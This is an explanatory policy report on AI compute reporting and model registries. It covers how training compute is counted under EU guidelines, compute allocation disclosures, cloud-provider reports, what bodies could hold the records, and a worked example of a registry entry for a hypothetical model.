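# Institutional venues for AI compute reporting and model registries

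## What compute reports and model registries are for, and what their holder must be able to do

Governments can use compute reporting and model registration to find out which powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models exist, who makes them, and how much computing power is used to make and run them. In a compute report, a developer or data-centre owner tells an outside body how much computing power it has used or plans to use. A model registry is an official record of models, their developers and a fixed set of facts about each. Both need a holder, which is a body that receives and keeps the records. "Venue" is a broader term for any body or forum that collects, holds, checks or exchanges such records, or could do so.

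Without these records, a government knows mostly what companies choose to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who run highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

### Compute as an early sign of capability

"Compute" is short for computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model. People often confuse it with speed because chip makers advertise speed, in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second and so can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 chips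 ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

The figure of 10^25 is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting duty at 10^26.

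Governments settled on compute largely because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. They base the estimate on the model's design and the amount of data, and need it anyway to budget for a run that may use tens of thousands of chips. They can't test what the model can do until it exists. A regulator told about a planned run can therefore ask for protection against theft while training is still under way.

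The link from compute to danger is looser because it depends on three correlations: more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of the three is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well a society copes with attacks. They conclude that a compute threshold should determine which models receive scrutiny, and that closer study of each model should then determine which safeguards it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reached much the same conclusion, that regulators should not rely on training compute alone and that, if they use it at all, it works best as a cheap first screen.

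Since then the proxy has weakened. Better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, and developers get more out of a finished model by using more compute during inference, when the model is run on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the thresholds it compared covers inference, though it still favours keeping them as a pre-screen.

Thresholds probably miss a large share of activity. Epoch AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took less than half of that spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, using evidence that emerged when the two companies listed their shares. If OpenAI's research budget resembles theirs, the final training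 runs behind its released models took less than a quarter of its compute.

One response is the compute allocation disclosure, a compute report that divides a company's total use by purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an invented example in which 64 percent goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. They want to slow AI development by capping the share that goes to capabilities research, which requires a trustworthy measurement of that share.

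### Three records that people often confuse

| Record | What one entry describes | Who would file it | What a government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute report | An amount of computing work, done or planned | A developer, cloud provider or data-centre owner | Who is training or running AI on a large scale |
| Model registry | One model | Its developer | Which models exist and who answers for them |
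| Chip registry | Advanced chips and who owns or hosts them | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | Who has the hardware to train a large model |

Developers also use "model registry" to mean a private database of versions of their own models, as the research organisation Convergence Analysis (2024) points out in its review of AI regulation. Official instruments also blur the terms. The 2023 executive order, for example, combined a compute report with parts of the other two records by asking companies for planned training runs, the ownership of finished models, safety test results and the location of large computing clusters.

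Chip registries are the least developed of the three. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) outlined an international registry in which companies would report every transfer of an advanced chip to a ledger, and auditors would use the ledger to look for missing chips. Each chip would carry a unique physical identifier, though how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question. They also wanted to know, before anyone built the ledger, how a corrupt or oppressive government might use it.

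A chip record would make the other two more believable. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor checking a compute report must confirm both that the computers in view do what the company says and that the company has no others. The second check requires an independent count of the hardware.

### Where the idea of a government registry came from

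States have long registered companies, securities dealers, handlers of nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Early registers for algorithms had narrower purposes. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 order, and in 2021 China announced a registry for algorithms that can sway public opinion.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published in July 2023 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, proposed that each country register large general-purpose models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself. For the United States, the paper suggested a secure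 office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. A developer that filed deceptively would lose at least its registration, a serious penalty because nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or buy its services. Unlike the draft EU law of the time, the plan included neither a public database nor substantive duties beyond registration.

Its enforcement relies on customers, who would ask for proof of registration before buying. This takes few resources but does little about a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research, the case that concerns Charnock and colleagues three years later. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), including Hadfield, developed the idea into a full design for a national registry that still required customers to check for registration.

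### The five tasks of a holder

A holder has to receive records, check them, store them securely, share them and trigger action.

To receive reports, the holder needs rules on who files, when they file, and how they count compute. Requiring filings before training gives a regulator weeks or months of notice, while requiring them only before public release gives it no notice of internal models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) could find only one openly available set of guidelines for counting compute. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, so a holder that adopts it lets the filers decide what counts.

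Most governments have barely begun to check the compute figures that companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all of them relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Checking could start with cloud providers, which bill by the chip-hour and so know how much compute each customer uses. They can also often tell training from inference, because computers that serve users constantly exchange internet traffic. The purpose of the work is harder to establish. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that safety research is difficult to tell apart from capability research and can itself advance capability. A holder that accepts allocation disclosures therefore needs staff who can judge research as well as measure compute use.

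Every other function depends on secure storage, because the records reveal more together than separately. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with every developer's reports would be "a uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage", and that even an employee who left the regulator for a competing company could take valuable knowledge with them. McKernon and colleagues list the entries most likely to do harm if leaked, including the location of hardware, the names of people with access to a model, and the results of capability tests, which could guide an attacker.

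But the holder must also be able to share reports, because a report that nobody else reads changes little. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers report to government and to one another, while independent experts receive the key information and advise both. The channel need not be new. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other US states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

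An entry above a threshold should trigger tests and a risk assessment. In an emergency, a record that links a model to its developer and host lets officials and the cloud provider shut the model down quickly. The holder may lack the power to order a shutdown, but it must be able to quickly reach someone who has that power.

### The kinds of venue

Seven kinds of body could take on some or all of these tasks:

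- a regulator, which applies a law and can punish breaches, such as the European Commission under the AI Act;
- a security agency, which is used to classified material and to threats against infrastructure;
- a technical institute, which employs researchers and tests models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute;
- an intergovernmental organisation, which member states create and which has its own staff, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA);
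- a summit or club, where governments meet and make promises, such as the G7 or the 2024 AI summit in Seoul;
- a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, which writes common methods for others to use;
- an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Several institutions can divide the work. A standards body might define how to count FLOP, a regulator might collect the figures, and an institute might check them.

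### Six tests for a venue

A venue, or a government behind it, must first be able to demand reports and punish false ones, because developers have reasons not to file. Filing takes time and may invite more regulation. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, in August 2026, but it is voluntary and unpublished, according to CBS News (2026) in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests instead selling the newest chips only to those who take part. This would work as long as those chips stay scarce.

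The second test is technical skill. A venue can hire outside experts, but McKernon and colleagues advise against leaving all the work to them. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Delegating the checks also keeps a government from learning to do them itself.

The third test, protection of secrets, takes in legal duties of confidentiality as well as defences against hackers and disloyal staff.

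Coverage is how many of the main developers and chip owners a venue can reach. Developers and chip owners are different groups. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Complete reports from all five could therefore still cover only a minority of the computing power. Cloud companies would fill much of the gap, because Sastry and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the data centres outside China that could train large models.

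The holder needs to be able to revise thresholds quickly because training compute is growing fast. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about four times a year since 2010. If that trend continues, a body that takes three years to revise a threshold will face training runs 64 times as large as when it started.

Last, the states concerned must accept the holder, which is the hardest test to meet across borders. The UN Scientific Advisory Board (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, observes that compute is contested because some countries already restrict exports of the key hardware. A state subject to those restrictions will not readily tell a foreign body how many chips it has. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that international meetings have turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as US state laws and foreign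 rules converge on similar duties for developers. Governments may well agree on what companies should disclose before they agree on who should hold that information.

A feature that helps a venue on one test may hurt it on another. Wide membership, for example, improves coverage and acceptance but gives more people access to the files. Suppose, for illustration, that each member state independently has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking what it receives. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 4 percent with two members and 33 percent with twenty.

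The IAEA faces a similar problem and restricts most of its database of nuclear material to authorised staff and member states. AI reports would be harder to share this way, because some member states would be home to competing developers, and a description of how one company trained its model could help another catch up.

A venue can ease the conflict by sharing its conclusions with members but keeping the underlying files confidential. Nuclear inspectors have a similar technique, the information barrier, which confirms that a warhead has the properties its owner claims without revealing anything else about it. An AI venue might tell all members that every training run above the threshold had been reported and tested, while only a small staff saw the details. Members would then have to trust that staff, and would argue over which countries it came from.

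## How computing power is measured, reported and checked

The main figure in a report on a model's training is its training compute, measured in FLOP. Developers can calculate this figure from the model's design or from their chip usage, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

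### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. To predict one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

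training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Engineers call the share of peak "utilisation". It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

For example, the first formula gives a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens a total of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This total is above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well below one of 10^26. If the developer trains the model on 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation, the chips together perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. The run then takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days.

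The two methods are prone to different errors, so a holder that receives both results can compare them. The first formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, and their developers should count only the active ones. Developers must also count a token each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's worked examples processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

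The weak point of the second formula is utilisation, which a developer can read from its own logs but an outsider has to guess. If the chips in the example had run at 30 percent utilisation, they would have done only 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 65 days. The developer also has to use the chips' peak speed for the precision it trained with, because chips run faster on less precise numbers and the Commission counts every operation equally.

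The Commission allows for these uncertainties by letting a developer use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, as long as it documents its assumptions. The developer reports the figure to two significant digits and describes its calculation. For the example model, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, and any figure in that range is above the 10^25 threshold. The margin matters more for a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, because the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. A holder that wants to catch such cases needs to see the calculation and needs reports from developers just below the threshold as well as above it.

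In the EU, a developer that estimates before the main training run that a model's training will use more than 10^25 floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep counting the operations used in training for the rest of the model's life, because later training can push the total above the threshold.

### What belongs in the count

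Both formulas work best for one long training run on existing text. Developers now do much more than that, so someone has to decide which of the extra compute counts toward the model's total. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table lists its main rulings for the 10^25 threshold.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the developer's own later fine-tuning | Yes |
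| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training the models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can download | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
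| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The simple formula, with its factor of 6, covers learning from the attempts but not generating them, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, each token it trains on takes about 26 operations per parameter, 20 to generate the ten attempts and six to learn from one. The general rule includes all of these operations, so a developer that used the simple formula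 would report less than a quarter of the true figure for this stage.

Merging models takes almost no compute, but the merged model's total includes the compute used to train its parts. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are under the EU threshold, but a model that combines them is over it.

A different rule applies when another company fine-tunes a model. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently this large.

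Some of the exclusions have sensible effects. For example, developers would have a reason to run fewer safety tests if they had to count the compute those tests use. The exclusion for parent models is harder to defend on grounds of risk, because a small model can gain much of its ability by imitating a large one, and its official count will leave out the large model's compute.

### How many models will pass the thresholds

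A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

They first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a compromise between 3.4, from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre building, and 6.3, the past growth rate of training compute. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the past, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest have taken about 90 percent of training compute.

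They also had to assume what share of each year's training compute goes to the largest model. They varied this share between 5 and 50 percent, because a smaller share leaves room for more models of nearly the same size. The figures below are running totals. They are medians from a thousand runs of the simulation with different values, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
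|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

On the median forecast, a holder with a 10^25 threshold would receive about 48 new models in 2028, or nearly one a week. At the top of the range, it would receive about 105. With a 10^26 threshold, the median forecast is about 34. Entries for the growing stock of older models may also need updating, so the work grows faster than the number of new filings.

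When Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, the real counts all fell within its 90 percent ranges. This is only limited support for the forecast, because they had built the simulation with data from the same years. The database leaves out less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. The forecast also leaves out unreleased models and companies that modify someone else's model. But it includes models that their makers will never offer in Europe, which the Commission will therefore never see.

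A threshold could instead move with the largest model. If a regulator covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify, with a range of 6 to 35. The regulator might update the threshold every three months. Few leading companies publish their training compute, so the holder would have to announce the threshold for developers to know where it was. That would reveal roughly how much compute the largest run had used.

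### Reports that cover all of a company's compute

Larsen and Dean proposed verified compute allocation disclosures in November 2026. Each company would log all its work, classify it and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them.

The log is a database of every job on the company's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. An entry for research also lists the code and data, any further jobs it started, and the AI agent that launched it, if any. An entry for serving customers gives the model and the number of tokens. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed not to keep it, and records whether the company later trains on that conversation.

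To classify the work, the company first converts its different chips into one unit, such as equivalent Nvidia H100 hours. AI and human reviewers then sort the research into "capabilities" and everything else, while the company estimates how much hardware stood idle. Capabilities are deliberately defined broadly to include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They also include customer conversations that the company trains on, which raises the capabilities share in Larsen and Dean's invented example from 64 percent for research alone to 66 percent.

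Drawing this line is the hardest part of the scheme. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does. They want companies to have compute left for safety research and for customers, whose access spreads knowledge of what the models can do. They seek a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even where they disagree about how much a given project contributes to AI progress. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. They also accept some misclassification of activities that use very little compute.

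*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project, the research group that also published the November proposals, would have avoided part of this problem. It suggested minimum shares instead of a cap, for instance 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company carries out openly. An auditor can check the customer share against accounts and traffic, but someone would still have to judge the research to check the safety share.

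An independent firm then audits the log and the classifications. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They argue that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then. They model a cap of 15 percent on capabilities work. If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish a company that had cut back sharply from one at 66 percent, but not to determine whether a company was just over the cap. They published the plan quickly and say that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

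The published disclosure could appear every two weeks. Besides the shares, it would give the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as non-capabilities, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. Readers could then judge whether the label fits. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish in documents where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires and move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible.

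Financial filings still leave gaps in what is reported about computing power. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, its filing did not disclose how much it paid each of its cloud providers, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). As of early November, it had also not attached its contracts with them for computing power. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The R&D figure does not separate research on safety from research on capabilities.

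Anthropic has published a little of that itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a measure of compute allocation. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute and research led by AI took about 12 percent, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the categories. It also calculates shares of R&D compute, while Larsen and Dean's scheme uses all compute. Their invented company would come out at about 6 percent on Anthropic's measure too, but would report 4 percent under their scheme. A holder that wanted to compare companies would have to set the same base for all of them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures.

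### What cloud providers can report

Cloud providers, which rent out chips, can report on customers that a regulator has never heard of. Their billing records cover every customer, including new companies, foreign ones and those that never release a model. They also learn of a large run early, when the customer reserves the chips. A developer's report covers only that developer, and it arrives only if the developer knows it has to report and does so.

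Even the largest developers commonly rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute each developer uses separately from what it owns, because some rely mainly on rented capacity. A cloud provider's report can be used to check these developers' own figures. If the example model was trained on rented chips, the provider knows that the customer used 16,000 of them for 65 days, or about 25 million chip-hours. It may not know the utilisation, but those chips could have performed at most 9 × 10^25 operations, so they could not have trained a model above 10^26. The total very likely exceeded 10^25, because the chips would have passed that threshold at any utilisation above 11 percent. If the developer reports 3.6 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is 40 percent, which is believable. A report of 5 × 10^24 would imply under 6 percent and give the holder of the two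 records good reason to ask questions.

Providers can also see how the chips are connected, which the UN advisers list as something an inspector could measure. Large training runs need thousands of tightly linked chips. The same number of chips spread across many small jobs is more likely to be serving customers or running separate experiments.

A cloud provider usually doesn't know how many parameters a customer's model has or how much data it was trained on. If a customer rents from three companies, its computing use is split across three reports, and only an institution that receives all three can add them up. Some developers own their data centres and so have no outside provider to report on them. Google both sells cloud services and trains its own models, so a report from its cloud business on that training would still be a self-report.

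### The dispute over compute as a measure

Compute is most clearly misleading for specialised models. A model trained only to transcribe speech may use 10^24 FLOP and still perform just one task. The Commission accepts that such a model is not general-purpose, even though it exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold for that category. The Commission still uses compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that even a small company can calculate.

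Better algorithms create a more serious problem for fixed thresholds. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower its threshold, and the number of filings would rise even faster than Kumar and Manning forecast. Their moving threshold instead rises with the largest model, so it would exempt many models as capable as those that worried governments a few years earlier. The threshold should fall if an ability is dangerous in itself, such as helping someone make a weapon. A threshold that follows the largest run makes more sense if the danger lies mostly in the newest models, whose abilities nobody has yet studied.

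Regulators could measure something closer to the risk instead of compute. In October 2025 the European Commission's research centre released six studies that examine capabilities, safety benchmarks, changes in a model's behaviour and the number of people it reaches, alongside compute thresholds. But tests have to wait for a finished model, and they become outdated quickly. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Compute, by contrast, is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Anthropic, which Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

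Another complaint about allocation disclosures is that a share of compute is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A low share for safety research therefore does not prove that a company neglects it, and a company could raise the share by running wasteful experiments.

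The case for measuring capabilities research this way is stronger, because compute limits how many ideas researchers can test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research compute with the same labour would speed up progress by about 37 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, assuming the company expanded its research compute in step with the help it got from AI. The exponents are uncertain, but if compute matters anywhere near this much, a report on training runs alone misses a large part of what drives progress. Lifland adds that if a government delayed only training runs, unused software improvements would pile up and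 allow a sudden jump when training resumed.

### What each report demands of its holder

| | Training compute report | Compute allocation disclosure | Cloud provider report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The figure and the calculation behind it | Job logs, code and staff inside the company | Chip-hours for each large customer |
| **Checking** | A few engineers who can repeat the calculation | Auditors who can judge research | Analysts who match the figures with developers' reports |
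| **Secrets at risk** | Model size, amount of data, timing of runs | Research plans and customers' conversations | Customers' identities and plans |
| **Frequency** | Before a large run and when the count changes | Perhaps every two weeks | Regularly, and when a customer reserves a large cluster |

A regulator with a small technical staff could handle training reports today, at least at the volumes Kumar and Manning expect for the next year or two. Handling cloud reports would require more analysts and legal power over companies that might not make AI models. Cloud reports also lose much of their value if one large provider does not take part.

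Allocation disclosures are much more demanding. Five companies reporting every two weeks would produce 130 disclosures a year, and auditors would need to be on site almost permanently. A holder can avoid keeping the most sensitive material by leaving the logs with the company and taking only the auditors' findings. It would then depend on auditors it may not have chosen, who might rely on the company for fees or access. Chips that securely recorded their own use could do some of the auditors' work, but people would still have to judge what a research project was for.

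## What a model registry records and how an entry is kept current

McKernon and colleagues specified the contents of a national registry in detail, including a margin of error for most numbers. Their registry would cover any model that passes at least one of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data, or 10^12 active parameters. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies to models that learn mainly from data in dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or that demonstrably make work in those fields easier. They chose the numbers in 2024 to exclude every model then more than a few months old and include the next generation.

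| Part of the entry | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, address, registration number, emergency contact |
| Identity | Name of the model family and of each version, release date, whether it is still on the market |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 percent, and average active parameters |
| Compute | FLOP for all training, including later fine-tuning, to within 10 percent |
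| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and types of data from a fixed list |
| Architecture | General type, kinds and number of layers, major innovations |
| Hardware | Total speed of the computing clusters, name of any cloud provider |
| Security | How the developer protects the model, its data and its code |
| Tests | Methods and results of whatever evaluations the developer ran |
| Use | Main purpose, other major uses, licence, which parts the public can download |
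| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release and what triggers a response |

A holder can use some of these fields to check others. For a dense model, the reported compute should roughly equal six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In an honest entry, this product can exceed the reported compute by 28 percent if parameters and tokens are overstated, and compute understated, by as much as the error limits allow. A much larger gap needs an explanation.

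The plan leaves out the sources of the training data and the locations of data centres. Companies would resist disclosing either, and a thief or saboteur could use the locations.

### Why the plan asks for so little

McKernon and colleagues want the holder to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose, and mostly information that developers already have. They would not require any particular safety test or make registration depend on passing one. They argue that the science of testing AI is immature, so licence conditions would slow releases and enforce standards whose effects are poorly understood.

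Much of the plan's design comes from older registries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company register several strengths of one drug together, and the plan similarly groups related models into families. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, the public can see how a substance is classified, while its full composition stays confidential. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must list who has access to them, and inspectors confirm what the laboratories report.

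The older registries match the plan less closely on timing. Drug companies register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacturing, and nuclear operators from the design stage. McKernon and colleagues conclude that registration should come before a product can harm the public, and for AI they take this to mean before public release. But they accept that a model can do harm earlier, through theft or a loss of control during testing, and they expect that governments will need earlier access in the long term.

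### Planned and completed training

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron, with 800 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. The simple formula gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so Heron will qualify for the registry, but under the McKernon plan the developer doesn't file anything yet.

If the law required developers to file before training, they would report the planned compute, the start date and how they would protect the model from theft. The body holding the registry could then question weak security while there was still time to fix it, and could tell a testing institute to expect the model. But it would also hold every large developer's plans months before competitors learned of them, including plans for models that are never released. Early filing therefore suits a security agency, or a regulator with similar defences. Filing just before release gives more accurate information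 and requires less of the registry holder.

When training ends, the developer can replace its estimates with final figures. Heron's total, with fine-tuning, comes to 1.6 × 10^26. The developer must also keep good records during training, because training involves randomness and nobody can repeat a run exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the log made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a model was made. A duty to keep records must therefore begin before training, even if the duty to file begins later. Keeping such records is practical. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the engineers' system wrote a file at each of five stages, from training to benchmark tests, and sent a copy to a central registry.

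### Internal use

For the next four months, only the developer's staff use Heron, mostly to write code and run experiments. The McKernon plan still requires no filing, because only public access triggers one. This rule saves work on models that never reach customers, but it leaves officials unaware of models that companies use only for research.

Other rules also cover developers' internal use of their models. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the EU, some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal by the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more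 specific information. Firms would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

An entry for internal use could give the start date, the tasks and the number of people and AI agents with access. The holder could then ask for tests before Heron took on more research. Outsiders cannot buy or try an internal model, so the holder would need a right to enter the company to check the entry. A national regulator in the developer's home country could have that right by law, but a foreign or international body would need the home government's consent.

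### Release, and who may see the entry

The developer files the complete entry before the public can use Heron. The holder gives the model an identifier, and a public website shows that the model is registered, so that customers can check before they buy. McKernon and colleagues would keep everything else confidential at first, partly because a closed registry meets less resistance and is quicker to set up.

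California relies on publication instead. A developer must publish a report on its own website with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. These fields carry little danger, so a venue that held only them would need little protection against spies. Outsiders can also spot mistakes in them.

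The most sensitive material can stay with the developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes technical documentation that companies must keep up to date and give to the EU's AI Office on request. This leaves less for a thief to steal from the registry, but officials have to know what to ask for.

If the developer publishes Heron's weights (the learned values of its parameters), anyone can copy and change the model. The holder can record the original file and its licence, but nobody has to report the copies. *Model Lake* (2025) counts more than 600,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and describes a "model swamp" in which users can't tell how models are related. Modified copies can also be more dangerous. In one experiment that McKernon and colleagues cite, researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. A developer can train a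 hidden "fingerprint" into a model, such as a fixed reply to a secret prompt, which helps to identify a copy once someone has found it but does not reveal copies that people run privately. For an open-weight model, the filing before release is therefore the holder's last good chance to prompt a change.

### A major update

Heron 1.1 comes out in the spring, after further training brings its total compute to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the McKernon plan, a version needs a full new filing if it exceeds the most capable model in its family by 20 percent in size, compute or data, or improves by a similar amount on a test of a dangerous ability. Version 1.1 used 12.5 percent more compute than the original, so the developer only adds its name to the existing entry.

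Version 1.2 then reaches 2.0 × 10^26, which is 25 percent above the original but only 11 percent above version 1.1. The holder should measure increases from the last full filing, because otherwise a developer could double a model's compute in four steps of 19 percent without filing in full.

McKernon and colleagues close two other loopholes. Every model in a family must meet the duties of its most strictly regulated member, which discourages a developer from putting everything it makes into one family. A version released long after the first registration also needs a new entry, though they give the limit as two years in one passage and three in another. They set this limit because algorithms improve. At the rates they cite, a given amount of compute could achieve after two years what previously took six to eight times as much.

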